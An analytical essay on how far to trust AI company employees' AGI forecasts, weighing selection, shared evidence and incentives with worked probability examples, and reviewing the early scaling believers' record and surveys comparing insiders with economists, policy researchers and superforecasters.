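How a listener finds an employee matters as much as how the company found her. Suppose that in 2015 a listener picked a name from a list of doctoral students in machine learning, before anyone knew who would join which company. Years later he asks her about AGI, and she believes it will come by 2030. Her belief has the full ratio of 1.5, even if she now works for a company that hires only believers, because if she had doubted it, she would be working somewhere else and he would still have heard her doubts. A visitor who meets her in the company's canteen gets a ratio of 1, because anyone he met there would have shared her belief.

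The share of believers in the whole field also remains informative. To find twenty believers, the company would have to interview about 33 people if p were true and about 50 if it were false. If it turned away 13 doubters, believers outnumbered doubters by 7 among the people it interviewed, which favours p by about 17 to 1. If it turned away 30, doubters outnumbered believers by 10, which counts against p by about 58 to 1. The staff are twenty believers in both cases, so a listener would have to ask how many doubters were turned away.

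Selection doesn't weaken the employees' arguments either, though that helps only listeners who can judge them.

### Evidence that employees share

Insiders' access to private evidence is a reason to give their views more weight, but colleagues mostly see the same evidence. Dietrich and List model this with a jury whose members all see the same evidence. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the hair as an ideal observer would, but it can't make the hair less misleading. An onlooker who knew that a defendant was guilty, and had watched ten jurors vote to acquit, would expect the eleventh to acquit too.

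Suppose that a company's internal test results point the right way about p with probability 0.75, and that each employee interprets them correctly with probability 0.7. Each employee is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before. For n employees who all believe p, the ratio is

(0.75 × 0.7^n + 0.25 × 0.3^n) / (0.25 × 0.7^n + 0.75 × 0.3^n)

| Employees who all believe p | Independent judges | Same internal results | Company hires only believers |
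|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 3.0 | 1 |

When the employees share the same results, the ratio can never exceed 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the listener's probability never exceeds 43%. The first few employees help by making it less likely that she is relying on someone's misreading. After about five, she has learned nearly everything she can from their opinions. Dietrich and List point out that if the evidence is too weak to meet a court's standard of proof, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't meet it.

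A government would therefore learn more by asking for the results than by interviewing a sixth employee. It could also ask a second company for its results. If those were independent and of the same quality, the combined ratio would be 9. But rival companies train similar models by similar methods, so their results are probably not fully independent.

The same limit applies to outsiders. A hundred economists who have all read the same public benchmark scores don't amount to a hundred pieces of evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an extreme example in which Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, a bystander has no reason to favour either side. By the same reasoning, if everyone at the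 leading AI companies is extrapolating one trend in computing power, a historian of technology who uses a different method could count for as much as all of them combined. Her method would have to be as reliable as theirs, though, which would be difficult to establish.

### Colleagues who follow each other

Employees can also agree because they listen to one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, and yet a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing them. Goldman shows why by splitting the ratio for two believers, X and Y, into two factors:

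- how much likelier X is to believe p if it is true than if it is false;
- given that X believes p, how much likelier Y is to believe it too if it is true than if it is false.

If Y follows X blindly, the factor for Y is 1 / 1. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, since 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

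Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues against the general principle that opinions which aren't independent add nothing, and says that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad quickly checked the answer first, or at least satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that her answer is right.

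Barnett replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how predictable it was. If an observer could be certain that Chad would write down whatever Beth wrote, their two answers are worth no more than Beth's alone. If Chad might have refused to copy a bad answer, his agreement adds a little. Goldman's calculation gives the same result, because if Chad checks Beth's answer, he is more likely to agree when she is right. So this objection doesn't change the case of the blind follower, but it does count against treating everyone influenced by a colleague as one. A researcher who joined Anthropic after going through its founders' arguments and finding them sound adds some support to their opinion, unless she would have followed her old boss to any company he started.

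### A reason to say yes

An incentive can be modelled in much the same way. Suppose that with probability k an insider affirms p whatever the truth, and that otherwise she judges like everyone else. Her "yes" then has the ratio

(k + 0.6(1 − k)) / (k + 0.4(1 − k))

For a listener who starts at 20%, this gives:

- k = 0: ratio 1.5, and the listener moves to 27%.
- k = 0.5: ratio 1.14, and she moves to 22%.
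- k = 0.9: ratio 1.02, and she moves to 20.3%.
- k = 1: ratio 1, and she stays at 20%.

Alice, the teacher who gives everybody an A, has a k of 1, so her grades provide no evidence. At lower values of k, a statement provides some evidence, but the amount falls faster than one might expect as k rises. An even chance that the insider would have said yes anyway (k = 0.5) reduces the change in the listener's probability from about 7 percentage points to about 2. At k = 0.9, the change is so small that someone might prefer to call the statement worthless. Bourget and Mendelovici show how to adapt their test for people who think a reason must raise the probability of a claim by some minimum factor.

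When several insiders affirm p, the strength of their combined evidence depends on whether each gives in to the incentive separately. Suppose twenty employees each have a k of 0.5, and each gives in or not independently of the others. If they all affirm p, the combined ratio is still about 14. If there is instead a 50% chance that the company has told all of them what to say, the ratio is practically 1, for the same reason that a slight suspicion about hiring weakened the evidence so much. Shares in the company are probably closer to the first case, since colleagues with the same shares can differ in how far they let money influence them. A communications department that approves every interview is closer to the second.

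### Statements against interest

An insider with an incentive to affirm p denies it only when she judges for herself and concludes that p is false. This happens with probability 0.4(1 − k) if p is true and 0.6(1 − k) if it is false. The incentive makes denials rarer, but the (1 − k) cancels in the ratio of these probabilities. For any k below 1, her denial therefore counts against p by a factor of 1.5, just as it would without the incentive, and lowers the listener's probability for p from 20% to 14%.

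If an insider's k is 0.9, the listener should therefore move up by 0.3 points after a "yes" and down by nearly 6 after a "no". The movements cancel out on average because her "yes" is common and her "no" is rare, so the uneven response is not prejudice against her.

In this calculation, an interested person's denial is only as strong as a neutral person's. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, goes further and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to the harm a foreign policy proposal would do, and that a neutral adviser can't provide this information. Her argument follows a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, who shows that a rational decision maker should sometimes choose sources selectively, even when biased advice is no easier to get than other advice and has no value in itself.

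Myers's stronger claim makes sense if an incentive works by raising the amount of evidence an insider needs before she will say no. Suppose the evidence an insider might see against p has these probabilities:

- Strong evidence against p: 0.24 if p is false, 0.08 if p is true.
- Weak evidence against p: 0.36 if p is false, 0.32 if p is true.

A neutral judge says no whether the evidence against p is strong or weak, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 against p. An insider with shares says no only when the evidence is strong, so her ratio is 0.24 / 0.08 = 3 against p. Her "no" has twice the ratio of the neutral judge's, while her "yes" has a ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of p. This seems a more realistic account of an honest person with a financial stake than assuming that she either judges perfectly fairly or ignores the evidence.

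A denial can also make an insider's later statements more credible. Suppose half of all chief executives would affirm anything that helped their company, while the other half always judge for themselves. A stranger from this group has a k of 0.5. If he has denied a claim that would have raised his company's share price, he must belong to the half who judge, so his next yes deserves the full 1.5. A calculating executive could exploit this by conceding small points that do him no harm. Listeners should therefore look for denials that significantly hurt the speaker's own interests. Statements by insiders whose interests have since changed offer some real examples.

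### When the explanations combine

If each employee has a k of 0.5 at the company where believers are three times as likely as doubters to end up on the staff, an employee's "yes" has a ratio of 1.09 with both effects combined. The ratio was 1.23 with selection alone and 1.14 with the incentive alone. An employee's "no" has a ratio of about 1.8 against p, compared with 1.5 for a doubter in the field at large. The ratio is higher because finding a doubter in a company that attracts believers suggests that doubters are common outside it, as they would be if p were false.

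Discounting employees' agreement for both selection and incentives can count the same problem twice. If a company hires only believers, its employees' agreement already has a likelihood ratio of 1, and learning that they are also rich can't lower it. Very high salaries might even weaken selection by attracting people who doubt p but want the pay, which would make the staff's private opinions more like the field's. Those employees might then be the least willing to say publicly what they think.

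Exposure complicates the choice of whom to ask. Suppose an insider's access makes her right 75% of the time when she judges for herself, but she has a k of 0.5. An outsider with no stake is right 60% of the time. The insider's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4, slightly below the outsider's 1.5. Her "no" has a ratio of 3 against p, twice the outsider's. She is therefore a slightly worse source of good news about her company's technology than the outsider, but a much better source of bad news. Her "yes" would be worth more than the outsider's only if k were below about 0.43.

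Consulting both advisers can backfire if they adapt what they say to who else is advising. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to stop consulting the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. A fixed k leaves out this kind of strategy, which could matter when a minister invites a chief executive and his critics to the same meeting.

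### What k leaves out

Nobody knows k for the head of an AI company. A listener who thinks k is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 can use the average, 0.5, when she hears a single statement, as long as her uncertainty about k doesn't depend on whether p is true. But she needs a basis for her estimate, and Vavova's independence requirement rules out picking a high k because the executive's forecast sounds absurd to her.

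The 0.6 is also invented. If people who work at AI companies are no better than chance at predicting when AGI will arrive, all their ratios are 1, and selection and incentives can't weaken them.

A denial that AGI is near keeps its full weight as evidence only if the speaker has no incentive to make it. Executives who want investment have a reason to say that AGI is near, but if they fear regulation they may have a reason to say that it is far off. Suppose an executive says "near" regardless of the evidence with probability 0.25, says "far off" regardless with probability 0.25, and otherwise gives their actual judgment. Either answer then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A listener therefore has to know which interest was at stake before treating a cautious forecast as a statement against interest.

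The calculations also concern what insiders say, which can differ from what they believe even when they are honest. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion, who sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results support, even if she believes something else after considering that diagnosis. Dellsén argues that experts' joint testimony is more reliable when they do this. An engineer could similarly report what her own experiments suggest about AGI and leave out the confidence she has picked up from colleagues, which a listener may already have counted.

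If money changes only what insiders say, an anonymous survey could reveal what they believe, and k would fall towards zero. But Goldman warns that interests can also make people's sincere opinions less accurate. An executive who has convinced himself of a 2030 forecast will give the same date anonymously, and anyone who trusts his answer because it is anonymous will give it too much weight.

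## The people who bet early on scaling

The calculations so far assume that insiders judge AI somewhat better than chance. The usual evidence is that a few researchers in the 2010s expected neural networks to keep improving as they grew, when most of their field did not. Some of them went on to lead the companies whose forecasts newspapers report. If they saw something that others missed, they deserve some deference, whatever shares they own today. But they may have been lucky, and they have had years to revise their memories, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence than what they say now.

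### What the believers wrote at the time

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, published an early version of the idea in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014). The paper argued that if some setting of a large network's parameters performs a task well, ordinary training will find it, given enough labelled examples. In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever traced his confidence to an old argument about the brain. People recognise an object in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few steps of massively parallel processing, so a network of 10 or 15 layers should be able to do the same. There was little theory behind this, and according to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, he and a fellow speaker admitted at an early talk that the excitement was based on results.

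In February 2016 he told Elon Musk, then one of OpenAI's main donors, that nobody could build AI because the key ideas were missing. Massive clusters of computers helped, he wrote, but "they play a less important role" than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had once let a lab run many small experiments, but engineers could now combine hundreds of chips to run a single large experiment. Because his opinion changed when the technology did, it is more informative than one he would have held regardless.

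These emails have their own bias. OpenAI (2024) published them during a legal dispute with Musk, to show that he had wanted OpenAI to become for-profit. Sutskever was also asking Musk for money, since his July 2017 email proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. But he wrote the emails before he knew how the bet would turn out.

Dario Amodei was also at OpenAI, which in 2018 published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis he co-wrote. It found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, and stated that more computing power seemed to bring predictably better performance within many domains. It said the growth in computing power might well continue in the short term, but that past growth could not show for how long.

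A much more exact prediction came in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives a version of the curve that includes GPT-3, the much larger model OpenAI announced that May:

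loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about a tenth. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give about 1.24.

GPT-3 was a real test of the curve. Branwen had suspected from other companies' models that the curve was starting to bend, but it held for GPT-3. He had been highly sceptical of the scaling idea when he first took an interest in AI, so his essay is a convert's account, not an early prediction. The curve predicted the loss but not what a model with that loss would be able to do, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, would appear.

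### What Amodei remembers

In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis was that clever techniques matter little compared with a few things, including raw computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a goal that keeps working at any scale. The document is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare it with his summary. He also remembered that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but GPT-1 was released in 2018, so either the year or that detail is wrong.

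Amodei's emphasis was different in an interview from the time, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), where he described a lab focused on reinforcement learning across many environments, much like DeepMind. The two accounts are compatible, since he says the document was never specifically about language. He also told Patel that when he saw language models scale in 2019, he thought there was only about a 50% chance that the trend would lead where he hoped. This memory is easier to believe than a claim to have been certain, because it is less flattering.

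### What the doubters expected

Some of the most important doubters were insiders. Branwen described DeepMind in 2020 as believing that AGI would require researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain, with computing power as a tool for the search. DeepMind had more money than OpenAI and access to Google's hardware. The evidence wasn't secret either, since Baidu had published an early scaling study in 2017. Inside information therefore doesn't explain who bet on scaling, because the labs knew much the same things and differed in how much they were willing to stake on them.

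GPT-3 did not convince everyone at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalled the consensus as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", because the model was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor but did only moderately better on standard tests. His 2020 essay made the harsher charge that AI researchers would offer the same public reassurances about risk whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their reassurances were no evidence either way about the hypothesis (a likelihood ratio of 1). But he was describing a whole profession by its tone, and some doubters did commit to predictions.

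One of them wrote *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, which predicted that people would make wonderful things with models bigger than GPT-3, but that these models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. It also predicted that abstract reasoning would remain a relative weakness and that little would come of it. The prediction about reasoning was badly wrong, though less clearly wrong as a claim about size alone, since later models also learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

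Other doubts held up better. *On AI and Compute* discusses the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who was pessimistic about the 2018 analysis's implications because its trend would soon have to stop. Growth did slow, from tenfold a year to the roughly fourfold that 80,000 Hours reports, although that was still enough for very large gains. In January 2018, Musk told OpenAI that it was certain to fail unless it merged with his company Tesla. He was wrong about that, but that December he told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", and they did need billions.

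### Games, robots and other bets

The believers made other predictions in the same emails. In June 2017 Sutskever called self-play, in which AI agents compete against one another, a key path to AGI. The challenge grows with the agents' skill, so they can improve without limit. In July he predicted that, with enough hardware, OpenAI would find the right algorithm for AGI by experimenting in a simulated world of competing agents. The table compares his forecasts from those two months with what happened.

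| Sutskever's forecast, June and July 2017 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bot wins at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game | July 2017 | Beat the best players in August 2017 |
| A complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that fool a network) | August 2017 | Did not happen |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Did not happen |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Happened years later |
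| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Happened years later |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Close, with GPT-3 in May 2020 |
| Hardware that gives a single overnight experiment a chance of producing AGI, then the algorithm | From 2021, then 2 to 4 more years | The leading models came by another route, and insiders still dispute whether AGI has arrived |

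Sutskever was right that hardware would matter a great deal but mostly wrong about what to run on it. One of his examples was Google's automated search for better network designs, which used a hundred times the normal computing power. Branwen, who had once been keen on such searches, concluded in 2022 that they had wasted computing power compared with training a larger standard model.

OpenAI had also built Universe, a platform meant to let agents learn from thousands of browser games. Amodei had been excited to use it to study safety by training an agent on one racing game and watching how it misbehaved in another. In July 2017 he told Wiblin that OpenAI was de-emphasizing the project. The many copies of the learning program ran out of sync, which made training difficult, and the team only later understood why.

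Some people outside these labs bet on clever design and lost. New Savanna, a blog, quotes a computer vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing network structures by hand, until a simple system trained with far more computation beat them in early 2021. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came to believe in scaling. A survey of people who believe in scaling today therefore mixes those who predicted its success with those who were convinced by the results.

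Reinforcement learning has returned since 2024 as a way to train language models to reason, mostly on mathematics and code. The labs of 2017 were right that it would matter, but they expected it to produce general intelligence through training on games.

### Everyone who tried

In a forum discussion about how far to trust people who work on AGI, one participant objected to comparing them with the Wright brothers, because we know only in hindsight that the Wrights were the ones who succeeded. The participant thought a fairer comparison would be a society that enthusiasts founded in 1863 to promote heavier-than-air flying machines. Another participant accepted this but thought the society's members had probably predicted flight better than engineers who had never thought about combining sails, bicycles and engines. Neither knew what the members had predicted. A member who expected an aeroplane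 within ten years would have correctly believed that one was possible but been thirty years too early.

The same thing happens when people quote AI companies. Collections of AGI forecasts feature the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody from Vicarious, which Wiblin mentioned in 2017 alongside OpenAI and DeepMind as a place to work. Someone who looks only at companies that are still prominent will find that nearly all of them made a good early bet, and may conclude that people who make bold bets on AI are usually right. Testing that conclusion would require counting the groups that bet on something else, including those that left no written record.

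### Luck or skill

Suppose that 100 research groups each back one approach to AI. Ten have real foresight and pick the winning approach 70% of the time. The other ninety pick it 20% of the time. Seven groups with foresight then succeed, along with eighteen that were lucky, so the chance that a successful group has foresight is

7 / (7 + 18) = 28%

One success nearly triples the chance from its starting point of 10%, and yet most of the winners are still lucky. If all 25 make a second bet at the same odds, independent of the first, about 4.9 groups with foresight and 3.6 lucky ones succeed again:

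4.9 / (4.9 + 3.6) ≈ 58%

The 20% figure matters a lot. Branwen says that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning would have fitted in a moderate-sized conference room. If groups without foresight had only a 5% chance of picking something so unfashionable, instead of 20%, one success would raise the chance that a group had foresight to 61%.

On the other hand, OpenAI made several bets. Amodei remembers its early language model as one of many projects, alongside robotics and games. If a group makes three independent bets and people remember the one that succeeded, a group with foresight has a 97% chance of at least one success, and a group relying on luck has a 49% chance. A remembered success then raises the probability that the group had foresight from 10% to only 18%. OpenAI did recognise which bet was working and put its money there while better-funded rivals hesitated. That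 took some judgement, though it is closer to reading results well than to seeing years ahead.

The successes of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are hardly independent. A group that had backed scaling by luck would have kept backing it, and the first success brought in money, staff and chips for the next. Suppose that after one success, a group with foresight has a 90% chance of another and a lucky group has an 80% chance. The second success then raises the probability that the group had foresight from 28% to 30%, instead of to the 58% it would reach if the successes were independent. Sutskever's record is more varied. It runs from images to translation to general language models, and nobody could be sure beforehand that what worked for images would work for text.

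### The slowdown of 2024

Late 2024 came closer to providing a separate test. Reports spread that making models larger was bringing smaller gains. Even Sutskever, who by then ran a rival company, said the old approach had levelled off, though some listeners put this down to self-interest. On 20 December OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* found that headlines the next day in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested progress was slowing. Its writer withdrew a June 2024 prediction that the next generation of models would disappoint. In about a year the best score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 4.4% to 72%.

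The reports may have been right about one method, but they were wrong about AI as a whole. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling faster since 2024, and by late 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Amodei told Patel that performance in reinforcement learning now rises steadily with each multiplication of training time, as it did with the earlier kind of training. He also told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic saw nothing slowing down, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the public results support his claim on this point.

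It is harder to say whether this was a second success for the early believers. Amodei counts it as one, because reinforcement learning was among the scalable goals he had in mind in 2017. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that progress would continue despite the reports deserves credit. But a hypothesis that covers both kinds of training is difficult to refute. If reinforcement learning had stalled, Amodei could have said it was the wrong sort of goal.

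### From scaling to dates, risk and society

To get from a scaling curve to a date for AGI, a forecaster has to guess how fast companies will add computing power, which abilities will come with a lower loss, and which of those abilities amount to AGI. Being right about the curve doesn't directly help with any of these guesses. Sutskever thought in 2017 that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. DCD, a trade publication on data centres, later quoted Amodei as expecting companies to pass that figure in 2026 and to want clusters costing $100 billion by 2027. Musk, who also believed in big networks, wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. But in 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, and Branwen thinks this has held up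 well. Moravec's forecast was mainly about the price of hardware, the part of the problem with the longest and steadiest trend.

Early believers in computing power also disagree about what its importance implies. The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known essay in favour of general methods that exploit computation, and Amodei regards its thesis as basically his own. But Patel, who has interviewed both, reports that Sutton is unconvinced by large language models. Patel paraphrases his objection this way: a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. A listener who wants to defer to people who were right about scale therefore has to choose between Sutton and Amodei.

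The early believers in scaling were sometimes too optimistic about risks in the technology they understood best. Sutskever gave OpenAI seven weeks to solve adversarial examples. Five years later Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would overcome them through size alone, and in 2025 he noted that this was still unproven. In 2017 Amodei thought it perhaps more than 50% likely that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to it, but he still wanted precautions, much as people install fire alarms. Loss curves can't be used to check that estimate. They matter for risk mainly as evidence that powerful systems will arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

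Their record is weakest on how people and companies would react. In 2020 Branwen thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race, and he later added a note to the essay conceding that it roughly did. In 2022 he expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He has since called this "the most important wrong prediction" of that set, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and its rivals rushed to follow. If he is right that nobody inside OpenAI foresaw ChatGPT's popularity either, then even the people with the best access to the product did not know how the public would respond.

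Amodei used to be frank about this limit. In 2017, when asked how much AGI would speed up science and change society, he guessed that it could make things happen quickly but added, "I don't really think anyone knows what they're talking about". Nine years later he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that he was most surprised by how few people seemed to have noticed.

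## Surveys that compare insiders with other groups

The emails and interviews of a few founders are weak evidence of what their thousands of employees think. To find out, researchers can ask company staff and outsiders the same questions. If insiders expect AGI sooner, the comparison may also help show whether exposure, selection or incentives explain the difference.

### The two-decade gap

*Selection bias from optimistic experts* is an early comparison, undated, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. It used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dataset, a collection of predictions. AGI research was then a subfield of AI, and its researchers are the closest equivalent in the data to today's insiders. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside the subfield.

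AI Impacts suspected that this reflected who enters the field. A person's forecast depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on traits such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. AGI researchers should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if taught as much about the subject.

That imaginary comparison is the right one for deciding whether to defer, because it separates what researchers learned in the field from what they brought to it. But nobody has made randomly chosen people learn AI, so AI Impacts' only evidence was the gap between the groups' forecasts. It admitted that either expertise or wishful thinking could explain the gap. The samples were also small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 from other AI researchers. Its conclusion that selection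 probably makes forecasts too early "by roughly decades" was stronger than this evidence supported.

AI Impacts also treated the two-decade gap as probably the most that selection could account for. That holds only if no other factor narrowed the gap. If knowing more about AGI made researchers more cautious, selection could have produced a thirty-year gap that expertise then reduced by ten years.

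Selection also biases the views of the people who don't become insiders. Suppose that people who follow AI expect AGI in 2060 on average, and that the tenth who expect it soonest, with an average date of 2042, become AGI researchers. The other nine tenths then average 2062. The researchers' average is 18 years earlier than the overall average, and everyone else's is only two years later, which is why AI Impacts attributed most of the bias to the smaller group. If half of these people had become researchers and the gap were still 20 years, each group's average would be ten years from the overall average.

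The even split may be closer to the truth for outsiders who know a lot about AI. A superforecaster who became convinced in 2021 that AGI was near might well have gone to work on it, leaving the remaining superforecasters more sceptical on average. Anyone who discounts the views of company staff because doubters chose not to join should also discount those of outside specialists to some extent, for the same kind of self-selection.

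This sorting would do little harm if people heard from each group in proportion to its size. But about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had on record targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

### A panel whose groups hardly differ

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, LEAP, the panel behind the 2050 date for AGI. LEAP's first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Most questions are about things anyone can check later, such as how much electricity AI will use, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

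Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would do so by chance if the groups held identical views, so the team concluded that there were no systematic differences. They said this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic than economists.

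If that is right, there may be little difference between ordinary staff and other experts to explain, and the dispute about insiders has a weaker premise than most people assume. But LEAP's industry group is a poor sample of insiders, because only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Dividing the panel also leaves small groups, which makes real differences harder to detect, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

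The outsiders had often chosen AI as a subject too. LEAP's economists include people who have written papers on AI or attend conferences about it, and its policy researchers come from institutions that lead the discussion of AI. If people interested in AI tend to be more optimistic about it, selection could have affected all four groups. The general public, most of whom had not chosen AI as a subject, expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

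Company leaders' forecasts differed from the panel's much more than the panel's groups differed from each other. The median expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Amodei had said that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Musk had endorsed a social media user's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. These forecasts measure different things, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

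The panel has since moved towards the leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 for a second time in April and May 2026. The question used a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. A fixed bias among the experts can't explain why superforecasters moved towards them. New public evidence could explain it, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI was outpacing most near-term forecasts. But superforecasters may also have started deferring to experts more.

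The 2050 date is the median only if most LEAP members agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that they don't agree by then, someone with exactly these views would not reach a 50% chance of agreement until about 2057.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

Both parts of that AGI question are about what LEAP's members will think, not whether AGI exists. Similar wording had already caused a mistake in LEAP's first report. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The report misrepresented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress. A critic who writes as titotal published an analysis of the error, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's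 *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting both the report and the announcement.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

This is more than double her own probability. A second expert who has the same view of the panel but thinks rapid progress is 40% likely should answer 41%. The question's wording therefore shrinks a 30-point disagreement about AI to about 20 points in the survey, which makes groups look more alike than they are. Some people probably misread the question and gave their own probability, so it is unclear what the 23% means.

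The finding that LEAP's groups hardly differ doesn't depend on this question, since most of the others ask about measurable things.

### Twenty-seven people from AI companies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to sampling ordinary staff, because they chose research and engineering employees at random within each company. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they contacted 4,866 experts. Their final sample had 69 economists, 25 AI policy researchers, 27 AI industry professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

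Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Range of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 7–20% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 16.1% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| General public | 18.1% | 5–25% |

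The average forecasts of economists and AI specialists differ by two points, while the middle half of forecasts within each group spans 13 to 15 points. Knowing someone's group would therefore hardly help you guess their forecast.

The main results combine industry staff with policy researchers, and so do the appendix tables on AI progress and economic growth. Even so, the pooled average limits what the industry staff can have said. If all 25 policy researchers had answered zero, the 27 industry staff would have averaged

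16.1% × 52 / 27 ≈ 31%

If the policy researchers had answered like the economists, the figure for industry staff would be about 18%. Participants were therefore far less confident than Musk, who in December 2024 put the probability that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100%. But the participants were judging which scenario a panel of experts would pick, so their answers may again differ from their own beliefs.

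A sample of 27 could easily miss a modest difference. If industry staff's answers vary as much as the pooled group's, a survey of this size would usually detect a difference between the staff's average and the economists' only if it were about seven points or more.

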